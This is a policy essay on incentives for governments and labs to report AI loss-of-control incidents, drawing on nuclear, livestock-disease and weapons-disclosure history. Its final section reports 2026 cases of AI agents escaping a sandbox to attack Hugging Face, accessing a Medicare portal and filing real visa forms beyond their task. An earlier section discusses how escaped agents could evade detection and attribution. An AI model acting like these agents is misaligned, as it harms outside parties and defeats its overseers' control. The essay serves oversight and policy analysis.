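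The treaty's list of covered facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States voluntarily promised to report such accidents if they might have radiological effects abroad, and the Soviet Union and the United States already had a separate agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons. India complained that the treaty treated countries with nuclear weapons differently from the rest, but ratified it because of these promises. An AI treaty that left out military systems would have the same gap.

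The convention sets no penalty for late reports or concealment, has no rules on compensation, and does not promise leniency to governments that report. If two parties disagree about what it requires and cannot settle the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but Article 11 lets any state opt out of these procedures. At least twenty have done so, including China, France and India.

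### How a state gets help

The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), lets a state ask for help whether the accident began on its own territory or elsewhere. Under Article 2, it can ask another government directly or go through the IAEA, specifying the help it needs where possible. The other government must promptly decide whether it is able to help, but it does not have to agree.

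Under Article 3, the state that asked for help directs the whole effort on its territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The helpers' leader supervises their staff and equipment day to day. Either side can ask to end the arrangement at any time. These rules should reassure a government that fears losing control of its emergency response to foreigners.

Article 7 lets helpers work for free or ask for reimbursement, which they can later waive or postpone. When they decide whether to charge, they must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. A poor country harmed by a neighbour's accident therefore has a good case for free help. The state that caused the accident has a weaker case, but could still get free help.

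The helpers also get legal protection. Article 8 bars the host country from arresting or prosecuting them for what they do in the course of their duties. Article 10 bars it from suing them over deaths or damage they cause while helping, and requires it to deal with claims that others bring against them. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, and a state can refuse to extend it to gross negligence or opt out altogether.

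Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and to use it only for the agreed assistance. Helpers must also try to coordinate with the host before speaking publicly about their work. A similar rule would matter even more in an AI emergency, because foreign technicians searching for escaped agents might see a laboratory's code or learn about weaknesses in a government's networks.

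The convention protects helpers from claims, but not the state they help. That state's neighbours can still demand compensation or restrict its trade. In terms of the inequality, the convention raises the value of early help but leaves the failure penalty unchanged.

Most of the practical help comes through the Response and Assistance Network, a list of national teams and equipment that governments have offered to the IAEA in advance. A country that needs radiation surveys, medical advice or laboratory analysis can ask the IAEA to find a suitable team. The teams practise together. The IAEA reported that eight countries sent field teams to a 36-hour exercise in Romania in June 2025, which simulated an emergency at the Cernavodă plant. Another 21 specialists trained in March 2026 in Okuma, a town affected by the Fukushima disaster, according to Devdiscourse's *IAEA and Japan Lead High-Level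 Emergency Preparedness Exercises in Fukushima*.

### How states have used the system

Governments use the reporting system regularly, mostly for events far smaller than Chernobyl. The IAEA's 2025 report counted 35 events that states communicated through its online system over about a year, along with more than 220 posts about the situation in Ukraine. Nobody knows how many events governments didn't disclose, so the figure can't show what share they report.

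Requests for help have also mostly followed smaller emergencies. Brazil asked for help under the assistance convention in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and contaminated about 250 people. Lebanon asked in 2020 whether the explosion at Beirut's port had raised radiation levels, and the IAEA sent a team to take measurements and samples, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. These governments needed expert help and had little reason to fear punishment from abroad, so their requests are weak evidence of how a government that feared sanctions would act.

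### Fukushima

The biggest test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The IAEA's own seismic centre alerted the agency's emergency staff 56 minutes after the earthquake. They reached Japan's nuclear regulator 39 minutes later and sent other governments a first message within two hours and twenty minutes of the earthquake (IAEA, 2011).

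After Fukushima, the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl, Japan gave its information under Article 3, the optional clause, and did not invoke the assistance convention, which governments had written for such disasters. Even so, 22 countries and the European Commission offered help through the IAEA. Before a ministerial conference that June, IAEA experts criticised Japan for failing to use the convention, according to Inquirer's *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*.

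Japan could hardly have hidden the accident, since television cameras filmed one of the explosions. Its prompt contact with the IAEA is therefore poor evidence that the notification convention works. Japan could still delay news of how severe the accident was. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, did not publicly acknowledge until May that fuel had melted in the reactors, and it admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

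Poor information can lead other countries to take stricter protective measures. Of the governments in a survey that NEA News reported, 28 told their citizens in Japan to follow Japanese advice, but 12 recommended leaving the area within 80 kilometres of the Fukushima plant. Japan had ordered evacuation only within 20 kilometres. The United States chose the wider zone partly because its regulator wrongly believed that a pool of used fuel had lost its water.

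The IAEA could not settle such disagreements, because its role at the time did not include assessing an accident's possible consequences or forecasting how the accident would develop. Elena Buglova, an IAEA emergency specialist, later told the IAEA that a mandate to do so would have left the agency better prepared.

Some of the measures against Japan lasted for years, although it had reported the accident quickly. More than fifty countries and regions restricted imports of Japanese food, and the European Union did not lift its last restrictions until 2023.

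### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September 2017, laboratories across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to harm anyone at that distance. France's radiation safety institute used the measurements and weather data to place the source between the Volga and the Urals. The suspected source was Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel.

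Russia denied that there had been an accident at any of its nuclear sites. Its weather service had measured unusually high levels of ruthenium near the Mayak nuclear plant, but the state nuclear company said the plant was not responsible. The IAEA asked governments across the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the ruthenium cloud, and none reported one. No state has admitted to being the source.

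Other countries had found the release and narrowed down its origin, but they imposed no serious penalty. They had suffered no damage, and Russia could dispute the remaining evidence. Even if the cloud came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the notification convention, because the levels abroad were arguably too low to matter for safety. Italy's proposal that states report every accident would have removed that excuse.

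A state can also interfere with the evidence. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Over the following days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the organisation that watches for nuclear tests. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary.

A government may not know about an accident that other countries have detected, so their readings don't always mean it is hiding something. In 1998 a Spanish steelworks accidentally melted a radioactive source in a load of scrap metal. The detectors in its chimney missed the release, but laboratories in France, Italy, Switzerland, Germany and Austria picked it up. Similarly, a country that finds unfamiliar AI agents on its servers may know about an accident before the country they came from does.

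### Kyshtym

Mayak was also the site of the accident that the Soviet Union hid for longest. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded there after its cooling system failed. The fallout settled over a strip of the Urals about 300 kilometres long, and the authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years. Mayak and its closed city did not appear on public maps, so the accident was named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

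Most of the fallout fell inside the Soviet Union, and no foreign government raised a public alarm. The CIA had reports of an accident by about 1960 but did not publish them. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. American scientists then found more evidence in Soviet research papers that described contaminated lakes and wildlife without explaining the source of the contamination. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

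The Soviet Union kept Chernobyl secret for less than three days and Kyshtym for almost 32 years, under the same system of government. The path of the fallout explains much of the difference. But by 1986 Europe also had far more monitoring stations, and the Soviet Union had a new leader who was promising greater openness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discovery. The American reports also suggest that a foreign intelligence service that discovers an accident may keep it secret to protect its sources or its own country's industry, so a government could be found out without being penalized.

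### The traces an escaped AI system leaves

Whether fear of punishment would keep an AI accident secret depends heavily on whether other countries would detect it quickly, as they did Chernobyl, or the state could hide it for years, as the Soviet Union did Kyshtym. If agents escape their controls but stay inside a laboratory's network, other countries may have nothing to detect. Once agents reach foreign computers, they leave traces, though of a different kind from fallout.

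| | Radioactive release | Escaped AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches other countries | Radioactive particles in air or water | Network traffic, new or stolen accounts, perhaps copies of the system |
| Who can detect it | Any laboratory downwind with suitable instruments | Mainly the owners of the affected machines and cloud companies |
| What it may look like at first | A leak at a local plant | An attack by ordinary hackers |
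| Clues to the source | The mix of radioactive substances, wind records, known nuclear sites | Payment details, network addresses, the model's files |
| How long the evidence lasts | Often months to decades | Often only until someone deletes the logs |

A victim's logs may show log-ins, commands and connections to other machines. Inhuman speed, or agents' written instructions left in files, might reveal that the intruders were AI agents. But criminals use AI agents too, so signs of AI don't prove that anyone has lost control. The best evidence that nobody was directing the agents is usually in the operator's records, which victims can't see.

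Cloud accounts can be more revealing, because a company that rents out servers knows how its customers paid and which IP addresses they connected from. If the agents in the hypothetical case rented servers through the laboratory's own account, the neighbours could identify the laboratory within hours. But if the agents used stolen cards or hacked machines in a third country, the records might point to an innocent person. The cloud company may also be abroad and unwilling to share customer records without a legal order.

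Computing use is another possible clue. A large model needs expensive chips, and copying one involves very large files, so a cloud company may notice the transfer or an unpaid bill. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers and would be easier to miss. Agents may also control foreign machines remotely while the model stays on its home servers. The laboratory could then stop them all by switching off the model, and investigators abroad might find only a few log entries.

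Investigators who identify the model won't always know which state is responsible. Copies of a private model would point to the laboratory that built it, but thousands of people may have downloaded an open model, and any of them could have lost control of it. As with the ruthenium cloud, investigators might agree on the likely source but be unable to prove it to a government that denies it.

Past hacks by humans give a rough guide to how long discovery can take. From the spring of 2020, thousands of organisations installed a software update from the American company SolarWinds that contained a hidden way in. A security company found it in December. The following April, the United States formally blamed Russian intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, attackers planted false clues pointing to North Korea. Escaped AI agents might be clumsier than professional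 spies or make no effort to hide, so investigators could find them much sooner.

People can also expose an accident that machines do not detect. A commercial laboratory has employees who may talk to journalists or move abroad, and customers who notice when a service goes down. A secret military laboratory has far fewer such people.

### How likely discovery would have to be

To discover an incident, other states must notice the agents, recognise a loss of control and trace it to the right country. Suppose the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before, are 80, 50 and 50 percent. The chance of discovery is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent. With the starting numbers from the worked example (a failure penalty of 40, a concealment penalty of 10 and help worth 10), a government gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent, so it would stay silent.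 If better logs and cooperation between cloud companies raised the three chances to 90, 90 and 80 percent, the chance of discovery would rise to about 65 percent and the government would report.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They would also change as the agents spread. Suppose each organisation that the agents break into has an independent 5 percent chance of tracing them to the home state. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent with ten victims, passes 60 percent at the eighteenth, and reaches 92 percent with fifty. A ministry that followed this reasoning would keep quiet while there were few copies to find and warn its neighbours only after the agents had spread, when the warning would help them much less.

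## Whether candour has earned relief: cattle disease, banned weapons and downed airliners

Governments have sometimes admitted to things other countries could easily have punished, such as infected cattle, secret weapons programmes and shooting down airliners. Admission alone has rarely earned them much relief. Other countries were more generous when the government had also fixed the problem or given up the forbidden programme. Several governments confessed only when others already knew or were about to find out.

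Some of these governments admitted an accident, and others admitted deliberately breaking the rules. An AI failure could involve both, because an accident at a secret laboratory might reveal a project the government had promised not to run.

### Canada's mad cow

On 20 May 2003 Canada announced a case of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in an Alberta cow. BSE destroys the brains of cattle, and people who eat infected tissue can develop a fatal human form. Canada's only earlier case, in 1993, was a cow imported from Britain. An inspector had rejected the Alberta cow at slaughter in January and its meat never reached consumers, so other countries were unlikely to discover the case themselves.

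Canada's trading partners immediately stopped importing its cattle and beef, according to Mathews, Vandeveer and Gustafson's *An Economic Chronology of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy in North America* (2006). Canada had exported 47 percent of its beef production the year before. Boame, Parsons and Trant report in *Mad cow disease and beef trade* that farm prices for cattle fell by almost half between May and July. From July to September, farmers earned 500 million Canadian dollars from cattle, down from 1.8 billion a year earlier, according to The Western Producer's *Canada penalized for honesty on BSE case* (2003).

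The bans eased unevenly. In August the United States agreed to accept boneless beef from cattle under 30 months old, and by November Canada's beef exports were slightly higher than a year earlier. Live cattle could not cross the border until July 2005. The US government had tried to readmit them sooner, but a group of American ranchers sued and won an injunction. A government that promises to lift restrictions may therefore be delayed by its own courts or businesses.

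Importers had some reason for caution, because nobody knew how many other Canadian cattle were infected. BSE takes years to develop, and laboratories can confirm it only in dead animals. But the World Organisation for Animal Health, then called the OIE, said its code had "never suggested a total embargo", even for high-risk countries, according to Just Food's *OIE to review BSE trade guidelines*. It warned that such bans penalised countries with open surveillance and might cause "a reluctance to report future cases".

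Farmers had a similar incentive. In 2004 Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, said that a self-respecting rancher would have "shot, shovelled and shut up". Canada nevertheless found more cases and had confirmed five by April 2006. It increased its yearly BSE tests about tenfold between 2003 and 2005 and paid farmers for samples. Foreign buyers wanted evidence that the disease was rare, and Canada could provide it only by testing more cattle, so the bans gave the government a reason to look harder for cases that ranchers had reason to hide.

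### Rules that reward controls

In December 2003 the United States also found BSE, in a Washington State cow that investigators traced to Alberta, and more than 50 countries banned American cattle and beef. The United States, Canada and Mexico had already asked the OIE for rules under which an isolated case would not seriously disrupt trade.

In May 2005 the OIE replaced its five risk categories with three: negligible, controlled and undetermined. Alex Thiermann, an American animal disease expert, told reporters that "the important thing is what the country is doing", whether it had one case or a hundred, according to Just Food. Under the proposal, a country with no evidence of safeguards would go into the bottom category even if it had never reported a case. A government could therefore no longer get a good rating just by finding no cases. This resembles the standing restrictions that encourage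 disclosure in Malani and Laxminarayan's model.

A country could still lose its negligible-risk status over a single case of BSE in an animal born within the previous eleven years. Ireland gained that status in May 2015, found such a case within weeks and reported it. It went back to controlled risk and did not regain negligible-risk status until 2021. Ireland's openness may have had more to do with the European Union's compulsory testing than with the new categories.

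The OIE's rules are also not binding, although the World Trade Organization often uses them to settle disputes, as MercoPress (2005) noted. When Brazil confirmed two BSE cases in September 2021, the OIE took two days to decide that the country would keep its negligible-risk status, according to Food Safety News' *Mad cows in Brazil won’t change country’s ‘negligible risk’ status for BSE* (2021). Keeping that status did not protect Brazil's beef exports to China, its largest customer, which stopped for more than three months under an agreement between the two countries.

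Both cases were atypical BSE, a form that arises spontaneously in a few cattle. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association (2021), an American industry group, complained that Brazil had identified them in June but did not tell the OIE until 3 September. It listed earlier delays of nearly two years in 2012, one month in 2014 and two months in 2019, and asked the US government to suspend imports of fresh Brazilian beef. A suspension would have been a concealment penalty, but the government did not impose one.

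The association's members compete with Brazilian ranchers. Slow testing could also explain much of the delay. Brazil sent its 2021 samples to a laboratory in Canada for confirmation. In the earliest case, a cow died in December 2010 and tested negative in April 2011, but an overloaded laboratory then delayed further tests, according to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012). Several countries restricted Brazilian beef when the case became public, but a Brazilian official called the economic effect "very low", Alberta Farmer Express reported. The OIE's director general said the organisation was "rather reassured" that Brazil had reported the case at all.

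There is no good evidence that the 2005 rules made governments report BSE sooner. *Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* found that notifications of animal diseases of all kinds rose between 2005 and 2021. It suggests several possible causes, including better laboratories, training, international pressure and large bird flu epidemics. BSE also became rarer over the same period as countries stopped feeding cattle remains to cattle, which makes it hard to compare reporting before and after 2005.

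In 2023 the organisation, now called WOAH, tried another solution and stopped requiring governments to report atypical BSE. Cristóbal Zepeda, who chaired its scientific commission, said this would prevent unwarranted trade restrictions, according to Beef Central's *‘Almost Zero’ BSE incidents mean countries no long have to report disease* (2023). Earlier that year, Brazil had lost a month's access to China and other markets after reporting one such case.

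Ending the duty to report atypical BSE made sense because it poses little danger to people or other cattle. Exempting small AI control failures in the same way would be riskier, since a minor escape from one laboratory may reveal a weakness that other laboratories share.

### Two downed airliners

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. On 9 January Canada's prime minister said intelligence indicated that an Iranian missile had hit the plane, and a video of the strike began to circulate. Iran admitted responsibility on 11 January.

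By then Iran could gain almost nothing from further denial. Some of the delay may have been internal, because President Hassan Rouhani reportedly did not learn the truth until 10 January. The admission set off protests in Iran and made it easier for other countries to prove their claims. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim, but Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine did not accept that Iran could settle the matter on its own terms, and took it to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

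The United States had admitted a similar mistake much faster. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, and the United States acknowledged it the same day. It could hardly have hidden it, since Iran knew where its plane had disappeared and that American warships were nearby.

Much of what the United States first said about the circumstances was wrong. Officials claimed the airliner had been outside its normal air corridor and descending towards the ship, but a navy investigation found it had been inside the corridor and climbing. The government did not admit until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. A government that has lost control of an AI system might likewise admit the escape promptly but mislead other countries about how it happened.

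The United States soon offered to compensate the victims' families, without accepting legal liability. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the two governments settled for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims. The UN Security Council expressed distress but did not condemn the United States, which could have vetoed any condemnation. The Council's mild response may therefore reflect American power more than candour.

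### Weapons programmes that governments gave up

South Africa, Libya and Iran disclosed secret nuclear work. Because the work was deliberate, they had less claim to leniency than a country that suffers an accident, but they could offer other countries something valuable by ending the work.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It did both before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so the weapons did not breach the treaty. Foreign governments had suspected the programme since the 1970s, and the IAEA was already checking South Africa's stocks of enriched uranium. After de Klerk's speech, inspectors visited former weapons sites, examined records and found no sign that any part of the programme remained.

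Other countries imposed no new penalties. But they were already lifting sanctions because South Africa was ending apartheid, so they might have imposed none even if de Klerk had said nothing. South Africa also had little to lose by disclosing weapons it no longer had, whereas a government reporting an ongoing AI emergency might still want to keep the project involved.

Libya is the clearest example of relief after a serious breach. It had secretly bought equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, despite having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 2003 its officials began private talks with Britain and the United States. That October, the two countries arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy, so Libya knew they had strong evidence. In December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

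The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its obligations, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Some of this relief had other causes. Libya had also accepted responsibility for the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing and agreed to compensate the victims' families, and the UN had lifted its own sanctions in September 2003, before the weapons announcement.

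In 2011 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, used force against an uprising, and NATO countries bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed him that October. North Korea said the earlier disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. NATO was responding to the uprising, not punishing Libya for its disclosures, but other governments could conclude that giving up weapons was dangerous. Libya's disclosure had also been incomplete, since the government that replaced Gaddafi found and declared chemical weapons he had hidden.

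Iran disclosed only part of its past nuclear work and kept its programme. An exiled opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and in October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full account of its past work. It also agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. The IAEA's board criticised Iran's earlier concealment but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council. Within months, inspectors learned that Iran's account had omitted work on a more advanced centrifuge.

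Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. The sanctions were therefore a response more to continued enrichment and unanswered questions than to Iran's admissions in 2003. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, near Qom, four days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about it. The three governments treated Iran's disclosure as a belated admission and gave it little credit.

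Iran later got sanctions relief under a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear work. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A government deciding whether to disclose an AI accident might therefore discount a promise of relief that a later president could cancel.

### An accident at a forbidden laboratory

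In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The leak was an accident, but the laboratory was making anthrax for weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans. The Soviet Union had joined the convention, so it could not explain the deaths honestly without admitting a breach.

The Soviet government blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Reports of an accident reached the West in January 1980 through a Russian émigré magazine, and in March the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet news agency answered the accusations in an article called "A Germ of Lying", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The meat story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard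 biologist, accepted it after talking to Soviet health officials in 1986.

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that military work had caused the outbreak, and Russia let Meselson's team investigate in the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Foreign governments suspected the truth within a year, but independent scientists did not publish strong evidence until about fifteen years after the outbreak.

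As with the Kyshtym explosion, the Soviet Union was not punished when its concealment of the leak was discovered, though suspicion of its weapons research grew. Even in 1990, after a defector had described the wider weapons programme to British intelligence, Britain and the United States raised the programme privately, partly because they did not want to undermine the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

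An offer not to punish the accident would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union to disclose it, because the bigger threat was to the weapons programme. The reporting inequality can include this threat. Let P be what a government loses if others learn about the forbidden project, including any sanctions and the value of the project itself. If discovery of the accident would also expose the project, the government gains by reporting when

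(1 − d)(F + P) < B + dC.

Suppose other states waive the whole failure penalty, so F is zero, but P is 60. The chance of discovery is even, and help and the concealment penalty are each set at 10. By staying silent, the government avoids an expected 30 units of P and loses an expected 15 in forgone help and concealment penalties, so it still conceals the accident. To change its decision by threats alone, the other states would have to raise the concealment penalty above 40.

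They could also promise to forgive the forbidden project, but a government could then break the ban knowing it could escape punishment by confessing if something went wrong. Requiring it to end the project, as in Libya's case, would reduce that temptation, but losing the project would still be a reason to keep quiet.

Governments might sometimes avoid this problem by limiting what a report has to reveal. If agents escape from a secret military project, other countries urgently need to know how to recognise and stop them, but do not immediately need to know what the project was for. However, the agents' abilities or the computers they came from might reveal that purpose, so a government could not rely on a narrow report to keep it secret.

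### What so few cases can support

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often candour earns relief. Governments chose when to disclose, and some disclosed because they already wanted better relations with the countries that could reward them. South Africa and Libya, for example, were both trying to end their isolation. A government with no such aim might get less relief from the same admission, or might not make it.

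As with disease outbreaks, the record leaves out whatever governments managed to conceal. Governments that admit something because they are about to be exposed may look less honest than those that keep a secret permanently, and may be treated more harshly than if they had spoken earlier.

An escape from an openly run AI laboratory would resemble the accidents more than the weapons disclosures. Canada's BSE case is the closest match, because its government reported a problem it could have hidden. Canada suffered large losses but kept looking for cases, and it regained access to markets as it produced evidence of its controls. A country that reports escaped AI agents might find such evidence harder to produce.

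## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting

In 2026 several American companies found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers or used them without permission. There is no public sign that any government warned another about these incidents. The companies themselves reported many of the incidents, sometimes weeks after learning of them, and kept reporting new cases after the first ones brought criticism and investigations.

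### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

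Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI did not make clear in its first statements when it had found out, and Arnold and Llerena's list of unanswered questions included how quickly it had alerted those affected.

OpenAI later published a technical report, let the independent evaluator METR investigate, and reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

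On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Any damages would resemble a failure penalty, because the state's complaint is about the break-in itself. But OpenAI might have been sued even if it had stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might have traced the agents to OpenAI. The suit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI lost anything by admitting its role.

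### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved public and non-public files from the portal, but the files held aggregate statistics and no patient records.

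Nobody noticed when OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its earlier test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

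Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September in New York, during the UN General Assembly. He had just told Altman by phone of Australia's "extreme concern", and he complained to reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. It also closed the portal and moved the data.

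Ministers criticised the delay more than the damage. Marles called the late report utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). At the end of September OpenAI apologised and promised money for better cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then called the company constructive and open since the breach became public. The government's tone had softened, but in October it was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

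Australia had started its inquiries before the facts were settled. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the portal, said officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Three days later, Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) that the portal's code seemed to direct visitors to data that needed no password, so the agent might not have hacked anything. Ministers soon released the text of OpenAI's email, which weakens that theory. The company wrote that its model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a test file there.

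### The visa applications

Another incident affected the American government. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, as Hoefer describes. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

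Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The next day it published a report on several unintended actions by its models, including the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

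The White House responded on the day Anthropic published its report. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. But it named no penalty for companies that stayed silent and announced no punishment for Anthropic.

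The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to flag incidents to the federal government. In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as a serious action that an agent takes without being told to and that breaches its operator's safeguards. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, which makes the definition broader than those in most state reporting rules. It does not count if the main cause was an outsider's attack, such as hidden instructions slipped to the agent. The guidance also covers near misses and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs,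 reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause.

Companies can share what they find with the three agencies, but a foreign victim would still depend on the company or on officials in Washington for a warning.

### No known warning between governments

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which also sent the EU's AI Office a report on Hugging Face. The US government isn't publicly known to have warned anyone in either case. The visa applications went to the US government, so there was no foreign victim to warn. Diplomats or intelligence agencies may have exchanged warnings privately, but no evidence of that has emerged.

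These cases are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether fear of punishment keeps governments silent about AI incidents, but they don't settle the question. The US government could have hidden the Medicare breach from Australia only if it had known about the breach first. No public evidence shows that it did, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government. In the Hugging Face case, any government could read OpenAI's public statement five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so an official warning would have added little.

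The clearest disclosure by a government came from Australia, which was the victim of the incident. Prime Minister Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach about four days after his office heard of it. Australia risked some embarrassment over its weak defences, but it had no reason to expect punishment for an American company's AI agent. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, but the briefings came from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

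One government body, the UK AI Security Institute, did report its own failures. In July it published its nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by agents. Its job includes studying such behaviour and publishing the findings. An army or intelligence agency that lost control of a secret system would have far more to lose by reporting it.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement to protect it. In July, they proposed that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents. In the Medicare case, such an arrangement would have helped only if OpenAI had told one of those governments before it told Australia.

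### Where the time went

Fear of punishment can directly delay a report only after someone knows about the incident. In the three incidents with known dates, much or most of the delay came before anyone knew.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | Time to detect | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
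| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | About ten weeks | A week or two |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | About four months for the first, up to two for the rest | A week or two |

In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office heard about the breach 93 days after it happened. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 55 days. It then held the information for about 29 days, and Australian officials took another nine to pass the news on to the prime minister's office. Fear of Australia's reaction could explain the 29 days at most. The last nine had more to do with a badly chosen email address and a slow chain of officials, which a promise of leniency would not have changed.

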